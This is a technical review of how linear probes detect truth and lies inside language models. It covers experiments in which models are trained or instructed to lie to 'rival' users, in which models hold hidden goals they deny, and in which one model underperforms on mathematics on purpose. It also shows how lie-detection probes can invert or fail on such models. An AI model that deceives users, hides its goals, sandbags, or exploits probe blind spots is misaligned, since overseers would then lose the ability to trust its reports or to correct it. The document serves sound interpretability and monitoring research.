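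|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the letter for that answer comes first or second in the alphabet | second (T) | first (K) |
| Emitted | the answer the model actually gives | 1, if it plays correctly | 0, if it plays correctly |

In this experiment, truth corresponds to world truth, action to context truth, and the ally trials to the cells where the two agree. The letter code separates action from token even when every user is an ally, but it doesn't separate truth from action, which always match in those trials.

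The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its answer from this activation, before any of the answer appears in the text. For each main run, Jayabahu collected 1,000 trials and set aside 30% for testing. The ally-fitted probe trained on about 350 ally trials, and the mixed-fitted probe trained on 700 trials with both kinds of listener. The scores below come from the roughly 150 rival trials in the test set.

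### Two scores that add up to one

On ally trials, the truth labels and the action labels are identical. Fitting a "truth probe" to these trials is therefore the same calculation as fitting an "action probe", and both probes assign the same score $s$ to any given activation.

Now draw two rival trials at random, $X_1$ with secret bit 1 and $X_0$ with secret bit 0. For the truth label, $X_1$ is the positive example, so

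$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}=P\big(s(X_1)>s(X_0)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(X_1)=s(X_0)\big).$$

The action label reverses the roles, because the game prescribes the answer 1 to a rival exactly when the bit is 0:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{action}}=P\big(s(X_0)>s(X_1)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(X_1)=s(X_0)\big).$$

One of the two scores must be greater, or they must tie, so the two AUROCs sum to 1.

Jayabahu checked this identity on 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the largest deviation was $2.2\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. The check tests the software, not the models, because the proof would also hold for random activations. The identity also holds for a model that breaks the rules, because the action label records what the game prescribes, but it is not guaranteed to hold for the emitted label.

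An ally-fitted probe with a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials therefore has an action AUROC of 0.994, and the ally labels do not distinguish a truth probe from an action probe. The low truth score also does not show that the model has erased the truth, because if the rival activations contained no information about the bit, the probe would score about 0.5 on fresh trials.

A final layer that held only the planned answer would also produce the near-zero score, because the bit and the prescribed lie carry the same information on rival trials. In that case truth would be the product of the planned answer and the listener's role, and no single linear probe could rank the bit correctly for both allies and rivals. Mixed fitting searches for such a probe.

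Two labels can also coincide on most of the training data without coinciding on all of it. Many lie detectors train on pairs of prompts, one with an honest instruction and one with a deceptive one. The intended label is "the model lied", but the label used in training is "the instruction was deceptive". If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, the labels agree at the rate

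$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big].$$

In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its $\gamma$ was 1. Trials from a perfectly obedient model cannot show which label a probe tracks. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its $\gamma$ was 0.785.

### Scores on rival trials

The table gives the final-layer truth AUROC of the ally-fitted probe on rival trials. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 in every row.

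| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, modified training algorithm | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, corrected rewards | 100% | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 |
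| Mistral-7B, original training settings | 53.5% | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained without the letter code | 93.7% | 0.165 |

The first row is the main result. Three separately trained copies of Gemma-2-9B lied to every rival, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006. Perfect rankings on about 150 trials don't guarantee perfect rankings on new ones. Jayabahu gives no confidence intervals because the exact class counts are lost.

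Gemma was the only one of four model families to learn the intended policy under the original training settings. Qwen2.5-14B learned to lie to everyone, which earns a small positive average reward under those settings. Jayabahu changed the rewards to +1 for the right answer and −2 for the wrong one, regardless of who asks, so that always lying averages −0.5. A Qwen model trained with these rewards told allies the truth 99.4% of the time.

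The two models that did not invert the bit learned to give every rival the same answer, which was 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0 for Mistral-7B. About half of these answers were false because about half of the bits differed from the constant answer. Jayabahu found this by calculating the lie rate separately for each value of the bit. He recommends that others do the same, because a constant answer produces an overall rate near 50%, which looks like lying half the time.

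The four-average model may explain why these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. A direction fitted on allies mixes the true bit with the answer the model is about to give. If that answer is the same for every rival, it shifts all the rival scores equally, so only the true bit affects their ranking. The same reasoning covers an instructed Mistral-7B in the plain game, where the probe scored 0.970 even though the model lied to every rival. The model told allies the truth on only 53% of trials, so its planned answers were almost useless for fitting a probe to the ally labels. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and no experiment has tested it directly. The exact scores are also uncertain, because an earlier Llama run with the same behaviour gave 0.881 instead of 0.815.

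The lie rate alone doesn't predict the score. The instructed Gemma model lied to about 80% of rivals, and its probe still ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. But every final-layer score in the main sets of experiments was 0.056 or lower when models told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time.

Within a single model, the inversion appears late in the network. In the reward-trained Gemma copies, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials well at layer 16 of 42. In one copy, its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. The mixed-fitted probe's score reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. Quirky models showed a similar difference between middle and late layers.

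The inversion also appears late in training. Jayabahu followed three Llama-3.1-8B training runs in the plain game. The final-layer score stayed at 1.000 until the model lied to at least 90% of rivals. In one run, the score then fell from 0.828 to 0.372 as the lie rate rose from 95.9% to 96.4%, and it later reached 0. The four-average model predicts a steep fall like this when the scatter is small, because the ranking reverses as soon as the action vector becomes longer than the truth vector.

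On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.000 for the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 for the instructed one. This difference could have come from how reliably the models lied rather than from reward training. The instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals and made mistakes with allies. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of reward-trained and instructed models from other families, all of which played the game perfectly, and every probe scored 0.000.

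### Why the mixed-fitted probe is a different direction

If a mixed-fitted probe's direction were the exact reverse of the ally-fitted direction, the probe could have scored well on rival trials, but it would have ranked ally trials backwards. The cosine between the two directions would then be −1.

For the reward-trained models from all four families, the cosine between the two methods' directions was between 0.91 and 0.98 at layer 4 and between 0.53 and 0.59 (an angle of 54° to 58°) in the final layer. The methods therefore find nearly the same direction early in the network and clearly different ones near the end.

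The four-average model can be used to interpret these angles roughly. In that model, the ally-fitted direction is the sum of the truth and action vectors, and the mixed-fitted direction is the truth vector alone. If the two vectors are perpendicular, with lengths $B$ and $A$ respectively, the cosine between the fitted directions is $B/\sqrt{A^2+B^2}$. Gemma's final-layer cosine of 0.532 then implies that the action vector is about 1.6 times as long as the truth vector, which is enough to reverse the ranking. At layer 4, the action vector is only about a fifth as long as the truth vector. But final-layer cosines were similar for models that lied to 47% of rivals and models that lied to all of them, so the angle can't be used to predict which probes invert.

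The mixed-fitted probe also couldn't have scored 1.000 by detecting rivals, because every test trial involves a rival and detecting one wouldn't distinguish between trials.

Mixed fitting had two advantages, about twice as many training trials and access to labelled lies, and Jayabahu didn't compare the methods with equal amounts of data. Extra ally trials couldn't have separated truth from action, so the labelled lies matter more. They are also what a real monitor is least likely to have, since people can't label a model's lies before they have caught it lying. The result shows that the bit is linearly readable, but not how to find the direction without knowing the answers.

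### Freezing a probe or refitting it

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or stage of training and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the model's activations may have changed, or the fitting may have found a different direction.

Jayabahu separated these possibilities by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to lie. The mildest is to consider whether telling a rival the bit is wise, and the strictest is to lie every time. Probes refitted to each version's ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on that version's rival trials. A single probe, fitted to one reference version and applied unchanged to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

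On the strictest version's rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both scored 1.000 on the ally trials. With a few hundred examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the two classes, and these directions can contain very different amounts of the action vector.

Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread of the refitted scores. Two versions produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Among the 12 pairs of versions with similar lie rates, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores, available for 10 of these pairs, differed by a median of 0.025.

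The activations also changed with the wording. From layer 16 on, changing the instruction moved the rival activations further than the ally activations in all 14 comparisons. The frozen direction still worked because these shifts mostly preserved the ranking along it.

A frozen probe can also do much worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted direction from the game with a stated bit and applied it to a variant in which the model has to infer the bit. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.282 at layer 32, whereas a probe refitted to the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score alone might have suggested that the model no longer represented the truth, or represented it in reverse. A mixed-fitted direction that separates truth from action in one game therefore isn't necessarily a general truth direction.

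*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports scores for frozen and refitted probes as a model trains on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score, which tests whether one direction carries over, fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The refitted probe's score, which tests whether any suitable direction exists, fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting therefore removes about half of the decline, and the rest could reflect lost information or a harder fitting problem.

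The token a probe reads also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes for a text's authorship trained on one version worked almost as well on the other when they read tokens within the text. From the middle layers on, the activations at tokens after the text accounted for the change in the models' answers. Jayabahu's probes read the last token before the answer, where such changes should have the greatest effect.

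### A bit the model has to infer

In the main game, a probe that recovers the bit may only be reading a number copied from the prompt. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the mixed-fitting result. The inferred-bit variant addresses this by giving a comparison that determines the bit, rather than the bit itself. For example, if queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 when P holds fewer than Q, then the bit is 0. Replacing "fewer" with "more" or swapping the two numbers would make it 1.

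The bit therefore depends on both which queue is longer and which rule applies, and neither fact alone reveals it. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes could read both facts perfectly at layer 8, but the mixed-fitted probe for the bit stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at layer 24. In the main game, the stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay here is good evidence that this probe doesn't just detect a copied token. A probe fitted to two of the four question templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on.

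Jayabahu used the same task for a second held-out-cell test. If every training question uses the "more" rule, the bit always matches which quantity is larger. A probe trained on such questions scored 1.000 at layer 8 on new questions of the same kind. On questions with the opposite rule, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, but 0.939 at layer 28. This change across layers resembles the one for negation.

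The main result was harder to reproduce with the inferred bit. The instructed Gemma model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the right answer 73.3% of the time. Its ally-fitted probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551, depending on the layer. An instructed Qwen2.5-14B, which lied to 63.9% of rivals, came closer, with an ally-fitted probe that scored 0.285 at layer 40. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie only to rivals about an inferred bit failed. On two sets of trials with Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers to allies were no better than guesses, mixed fitting reached only 0.87 and 0.96. Nobody has yet shown that ally-only fitting scores near zero and mixed fitting scores perfectly in a model that lies reliably and has to infer the truth.

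### Below-chance scores outside the game

No one seems to have independently replicated the game or published a reply to it. Jayabahu cites below-chance scores from a more realistic setting, where Taufeeque and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.376 on data outside the probes' training domain after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The scores varied widely across their four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. Aliasing could produce scores like these, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it did.

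*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel, studying models that pretend not to know the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an existing lie-detection probe at layer 20 scored 0.12 on these lies. A probe trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the network, scored 0.936, so the low score at layer 20 did not mean that the model lacked information that could separate lies from honest answers.

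Much of that information may have been about wording. Nearly all the lies were some form of "I do not know", and checking for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies with identical wording, the middle-layer probe's score fell to 0.779. The inversion occurs earlier in the network than in Jayabahu's game, so the two results may have different causes.

### Readable truth and truth the model uses

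A probe can read a bit that the model doesn't use when it answers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes three claims about a feature. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from data like the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a relevant change to the input. It is steerable if the model uses the signal to make its decisions. Held-out-cell tests check whether a feature is strongly decodable, but they don't show whether it is steerable.

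Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations while models answered rivals. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the unaltered model told the truth on 41.9% of rival trials whose bit was 1. Adding or subtracting the mixed-fitted direction at layer 32 produced shares from 36.5% to 52.4%. The ally-fitted direction, which detects the truth much less accurately on rival trials, produced shares from 16.1% to 92.9%. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

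This ordering makes sense if the ally-fitted direction contains the planned answer, because pushing along it would then change what the model is about to say. The two directions nearly coincide at layers 8 and 16, and they had similar effects there. At layers 24 and 32, the ally-fitted direction had a clearly larger effect. At layer 40, near the end of the network, neither had much effect, although the directions were further apart there than at any other layer tested.

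Even a large steering effect wouldn't have shown that the model uses the truth, because Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial. A vector that only makes the model say "1" more often will seem to make it more honest whenever the bit is 1. In the models with an inferred bit, where the share of truthful answers could rise or fall for either value of the bit, it usually rose for one value and fell for the other, as it would if the vector biased the model towards one answer.

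Removing the direction was also inconclusive. The reward-trained Gemma model behaved as before, but a newly trained probe could still read the bit from the activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The unchanged behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the bit.

The gap between reading and steering also appears outside this game. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, for concepts including truthfulness, the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best steers it. One reason is that the best probe tilts away from the difference between the class averages. The tilt helps classification but need not affect the model's behavior.

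In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation made steering considerably better, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The same restriction might make a probe for the secret bit better at changing the answer and only slightly less accurate, though nobody has tried this on Jayabahu's models.

Failed steering is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that when language models answered medical questions, adding a fixed direction to the residual stream did not correct errors that a probe could detect. But erasing the information the probe could read lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, more than erasing an arbitrary direction would, so the models seem to have used something related to that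 information.

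## Premises that agree or conflict with what the model has learned

In Jayabahu's game, the secret bit exists only in the prompt, so the model learned nothing about it in training that the prompt could contradict. With a question about geography or science, the model may have learned the answer in training, and the prompt can agree or disagree with that answer. The question about New York's shortest day covers every combination of context truth and world truth.

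| Premise in the prompt | Proposed month | True given the premise | True in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York is in the northern hemisphere | December | yes | yes |
| New York is in the northern hemisphere | June | no | no |
| New York is in the southern hemisphere | December | no | yes |
| New York is in the southern hemisphere | June | yes | no |

A held-out-cell test would train a probe on the first two rows, or on the same answers without a premise, and score it on the last two. The closest studies cover the first two rows well, but they either cover the last two only partly or compare them with the first two using a measure other than a probe's ranking.

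### From bare questions to questions with premises

Schouten and colleagues measured how much a premise changes a probe's score. Their prompts end by calling a hypothesis either "correct" or "incorrect", and they combine the probe's outputs for the two versions into one probability. Because every hypothesis appears with both words, a probe can't separate true hypotheses from false ones just by favoring one word. The premise effect is the hypothesis's probability after an affirmed premise minus its probability with no premise. It should be positive when the premise entails the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it.

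They trained some probes without premises and others with every premise marked correct. In one dataset, EntailmentBank, the premises are school-science facts that support the right answer to a question. On Llama2-7b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24 when the premises were present. A probe trained with the premises gave 0.92 and 0.10.

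These scores cover only the agreement cells, because the premises are true and support the correct answer. A premise might even help a world-truth probe by triggering recall of something the model had already learned.

In the second dataset, SNLI, the model can't have learned whether a hypothesis is true, because each premise describes a picture that the model can't see and the hypothesis is another claim about that picture. On Llama2-13b, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average score of 0.86 when the premise entailed them and 0.14 when it contradicted them. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the hypotheses, which partly reveals their labels in SNLI. On Llama2-7b, one unsupervised probe reached 63% accuracy while showing no sensitivity to the premises. The gap also depends on the probe, since difference in means on Llama2-13b gave average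 scores of only 0.58 and 0.41. Still, the logistic regression result is fairly good evidence that a direction found without context can represent context truth when the model has no stored answer.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests probes on tasks that differ more from their training data. It trains them on plain statements such as "The salmon is a fish", then tests them on answers to questions about a passage and on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The paper reports that the probes generalised to both tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, and that worked examples and a list of possible answers usually helped.

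None of the passages was deliberately false, so these tests also cover only cases where context truth and world truth agree. The news summaries are the most informative, because the model is less likely to have memorised who was a shot behind the leaders at a golf tournament than a fact from a science lesson. But the true summaries came from one dataset and the false ones from another, so a probe could rely on any difference in style between them.

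The same paper also put errors into the context. Before some exam questions, the prompt showed five answered examples, three of them wrong. The probes scored almost the same as when all five were right. It is useful in practice to know that a few nearby errors barely change a probe's score, but these errors don't make context truth differ from world truth, because a wrong answer to an earlier question doesn't imply anything about the last one.

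Irrelevant text can also change a probe's score. Schouten and colleagues replaced each premise with random letters or an unrelated premise, then divided the size of the change by the size of the premise effect. For probes trained without premises, this ratio was often close to 1, so irrelevant text changed the score about as much as a relevant premise did. For probes trained with premises, it was roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The ratio ignores the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may have shifted every score the same way, which would make a probe's threshold inaccurate but not affect its AUROC.

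### When the prompt calls a true premise incorrect

To get closer to the last two rows of the New York table, Schouten and colleagues marked the true premises "incorrect". Each of the two policies, following the prompt and relying on the model's own view of the premise, has its own error score. Let $p_0$ be the hypothesis's probability without a premise, $p_+$ its probability when the prompt affirms the premise, and $p_-$ its probability when the prompt denies the premise. Then

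$$E_3=\max\!\left(\frac{p_--p_0}{p_+-p_0},\,0\right),\qquad E_4=\left|\frac{p_--p_+}{p_+-p_0}\right|.$$

$E_3$ is the share of the premise effect that remains when the premise is denied. It should be zero for a model that follows the prompt, because a denied premise shouldn't support the hypothesis. $E_4$ is the share that the denial removes, and it should be zero for a model that relies on what it has learned. For example, if the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, $E_3$ is 0.25 and $E_4$ is 0.75. The two scores add up to 1 whenever $p_-$ lies between the other two probabilities.

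The table gives average probabilities and error scores for logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b, each from its most accurate layer.

| Dataset and training | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
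| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, no premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

On the science questions, denying the premises removed most of their effect. On the picture descriptions, it made little difference to the average probabilities. The error scores average a ratio computed for each example, so they can't be recovered from the average probabilities, and examples with a small premise effect can weigh heavily.

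That is the reverse of what the names of the two policies suggest. The model may well have learned school science, but it can't have learned about a picture it has never seen. A low $E_4$ on SNLI is therefore unlikely to mean that the model relied on what it had learned over the prompt. More probably, the description and the hypothesis share words and topics, and calling the description incorrect does little to weaken that association. A denied description can also leave the hypothesis open, as with the children who may still be wet. $E_4$ can't distinguish between these causes because it measures only whether a denial changes the score.

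The science questions with denied premises are this study's closest equivalent to a held-out-cell test, because the probes trained with premises were trained only on affirmed ones. With the premises denied, the logistic regression probe still favoured right answers over wrong ones, 0.60 to 0.40 on average, while the difference-in-means probe had almost no preference (0.52 to 0.49). If each denial reversed the answer, the difference-in-means result would mean, under the four-average model, that context truth and world truth have nearly equal weight. But if the denials only left the answers open, a probe that tracked only context truth would give the same result. A premise stating outright that New York is in the southern hemisphere would distinguish the two explanations.

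Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama2-7b where a probe could tell right answers from wrong ones while ignoring the premises. In quirky models, by contrast, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer whichever name the prompt contained. One reason may be that a premise is evidence about which answer is right, while the name "Bob" only indicates which answer to give. In OLMo-7B, the balance between the two error scores also changed with instruction tuning. The later layers of the tuned version responded more to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise than those of the untuned version.

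The steering experiments in Jayabahu's game did not settle whether models use the truth information that probes detect. Schouten and colleagues tested this in Llama2-13b by shifting the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14. They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. The probe's probability that the hypothesis was true fell when the premise entailed it and rose when the premise contradicted it, as expected if the model uses the premise's position along that direction to judge what follows from the premise.

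The largest change was about ten percentage points. Depending on the training data, the most accurate probes on this model placed right and wrong answers 40 to 80 points apart when the prompt affirmed the premises, so most of the gap remained. The premises were true, and the model may have recalled the answer as well as inferring it from the text. Logistic regression directions had a smaller effect than difference-in-means directions, as Marks and Tegmark also found.

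### The angle between truth vectors

Adarsh and colleagues used passages that openly contradict the model's stored knowledge, but compared directions instead of transferring a probe. They gave a model a claim and told it to support or refute the claim, once with a passage and once without. They computed each claim's truth vector by subtracting the activation just before the false answer from the activation just before the true answer. They then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage and averaged it over claims.

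In all four models, the two vectors were close to perpendicular in early layers and drew together in the middle ones. The angle between them then levelled off or grew again, depending on the dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, the convergence began around layer 9 and was greatest near layer 15. In two smaller models, it began at layers 14 to 16 and was greatest at layers 20 to 25. The vectors did not become parallel in any model.

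One dataset, ConflictQA, has passages that agree with a model's stored knowledge and passages that contradict it. The angle was consistently larger for the contradicting passages, and in three of the models it grew again in the later layers. Since any added text changes the angle somewhat, Adarsh and colleagues also measured it with random character strings of the same length. The table shows how many degrees larger the final-layer angle was with a real passage than with a random string.

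| Model | Contradicting passage | Agreeing passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.3 | −3.1 |

The four-average model may explain this difference. Adarsh and colleagues label answers by world truth, so the truth vector points along $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{a}$ when the passage agrees with reality and along $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}$ when it doesn't. If the vector without a passage contained only the world-truth part, $\mathbf{b}$, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ were perpendicular, both passages would turn it by the same angle. If it also contained some of $\mathbf{a}$, an agreeing passage would turn it less than a contradicting one. The measurements fit the second case, as though the language model treated reality as the context when the prompt supplies no other.

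We can predict a probe's AUROC from its angle to the difference between true and false answers. Suppose these answers lie 4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998 for a probe aligned with the difference. If the probe is 50° off, the separation along it is $4\cos 50°\approx2.6$ standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.97. The AUROC falls to 0.81 at 72° and 0.5 at 90°. An increase of 22°, like the one in Llama, could therefore lower the AUROC slightly or severely, depending on the starting angle.

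The published angles can't be used this way directly, because each is the angle between two vectors for a single claim, and those vectors contain much besides truth. For a true claim, the vectors with and without the passage both also point from the answer "no" to the answer "yes", which makes the angle between them smaller. Details specific to the claim and its passage would make the angle larger. A probe averages over many claims, so either effect could make the angle between two probes differ from the average angle between single-claim vectors.

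The most important comparison, between agreeing and contradicting passages, is also missing. Each kind's angle to the no-passage condition is known, but these two angles don't determine the angle between the two kinds. Angles of 50° and 70°, for example, would allow anything from 20° to 120°. With the same separation of 4, a probe trained on agreeing passages could then score anywhere from 0.996 to 0.08 on contradicting ones. ConflictQA already contains both kinds, so the test wouldn't need a new dataset.

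The data would complicate such a test. The ConflictQA passages came from work on larger models, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the four models they studied may never have learned some of the facts. A passage can also contradict a wrong answer that the model has learned, in which case the passage agrees with the world. The angles were measured only on claims for which the model gave the requested answer in all four prompts. With a passage present, Llama gave the requested answer on only 51% of the contradicting examples and 41% of the agreeing ones.

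### False facts that a prompt or fine-tuning implants

A short passage may be too unconvincing to outweigh what a model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried much harder to make a model accept false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity.

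Their prompting method used the most effective of 20 system prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. A second method edited the weights directly but had little effect. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Prompting creates a disagreement cell, since the claim is true according to the prompt and false in reality. Fine-tuning changes the model's stored knowledge instead, and the prompt no longer contains the claim. World truth and learned truth then differ, though the two-by-two grid treats them as one label. A probe that classified the cake claim as true in a fine-tuned model would be wrong by the dataset's labels, but it might correctly detect what the model has learned.

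Prompting and fine-tuning both changed the model's behaviour well beyond simple repetition. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for example, the model would use the false temperature. But when Slocum and colleagues compared internal representations, using linear probes among other tools, facts from the prompt remained distinct from genuine knowledge. Facts from fine-tuning often resembled genuine knowledge, except when they contradicted basic facts about the world. The model also tended to abandon beliefs from a prompt when the researchers told it to reason from first principles or had another model argue against the claim, but it kept most beliefs from fine-tuning.

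Slocum and colleagues infer that a prompted model still "knows" the claim is false. The behavioural evidence supports this, but a distinct representation is weaker evidence than a low truth score. In the four-average model, a claim that is true in context and false in the world can differ from genuine facts only along the agreement vector, and a truth probe can still classify it as true. Testing whether a probe follows the prompt or the stored fact requires ranking the implanted claim against its true counterpart.

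Even fine-tuning doesn't always give a model a consistent belief. A model fine-tuned on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe for "what the model has learned" may therefore also need labels for each context.

### Falsehoods settled by the transcript or by memory

If one direction represented both kinds of truth, a probe that had learned to detect contradictions of the text would also detect contradictions of stored knowledge. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Telling FIBS*. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript contains clear evidence against it, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. A falsehood is introspective if nobody could identify it without knowing something about the specific model. False statements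 about well-known facts fall in between, because the transcript doesn't show that they are false, but any competent model should have learned that they are.

The training set has 163,016 transcripts, and most of the falsehoods in it are contextual. In many transcripts, a user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies yes or no. The probes range from logistic regressions on single tokens to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens.

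These probes did well on introspective falsehoods. One test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China sometimes give false answers. All four kinds of probe separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Another test used eight versions of a model, each of which had learned a hidden goal and learned to deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from denials of goals that the model didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

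Contradicting the transcript and contradicting memory therefore seem to have much in common inside these models. The comparison is imperfect because the training data are mostly, but not entirely, contextual, so the probes may also have learned something about stored facts. On hidden goals, a simpler method that compares the model's output probabilities for admitting and denying a lie did about as well as the transformer probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

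This transfer also doesn't test what happens when the transcript and the model's memory disagree. In training, the transcript usually determines whether a statement is true, but in these tests it doesn't contain the relevant information, so the model has to rely on memory. A probe could succeed on both by detecting a conflict with whichever source is available. Statements that contradict the transcript are defined as false even if they are true in reality, but the main results don't score them separately.

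A third test comes closer to a direct conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from a supposed answer key that contradicted the model's remembered answer. They sampled each prompt repeatedly until the model had sometimes followed the hint and sometimes kept its own answer. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the transformer probe distinguished almost perfectly between responses that followed the hint and those that didn't.

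However, the probe evaluated the model's reply to a follow-up question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" After the model has followed the hint, "yes" is false whichever letter is correct. The probe can get this right by detecting that the model changed its answer, without ranking the two letters by either kind of truth.

The transcript can also change the probe's result for a single belief. One hidden-goal model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt identified a free-tier user, the AUROC fell to 0.75. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged only 2% of the false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues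 suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, doesn't believe it has the goal.

The hidden-goal model with the lowest AUROC, 0.63, had learned to underperform on mathematics. The AUROC for its denials rose to 0.93 once the transcript included an example of it underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal. The probe may also detect falsehoods more reliably from evidence in the text than from evidence in the model's memory, because it was trained mostly on contextual falsehoods. Including an example of the model trying its best at mathematics would help to decide between these explanations, because the transcript would then conflict with the model's training.

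## Opposite-day instructions, personas and long conversations

An instruction, a character description or a long conversation can lead a model to give false answers without any fine-tuning. Probes worked better on negated statements once their training data included negations. Similarly, including one context that reverses the model's answers might produce a direction that holds in other contexts. In experiments from 2026, this worked for short persona prompts but not for long conversations.

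### Opposite day

In January 2026, researchers published a test of this idea on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, inserted each possible answer as its reply and recorded the activations after the answer. A logistic regression on these activations learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

The training questions covered general facts and were asked either with no preceding conversation or after one in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model played along in that conversation, for instance by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. Factual answers counted as factual in both settings, so a direction that tracked only the model's likely reply would have failed on the opposite-day examples.

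The researchers then tested the direction after long conversations that were not in its training data. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it goes along with a user's ideas about chakras, which some spiritual traditions regard as energy centres in the body. The table shows the percentage of the model's own answers that were factual.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
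|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
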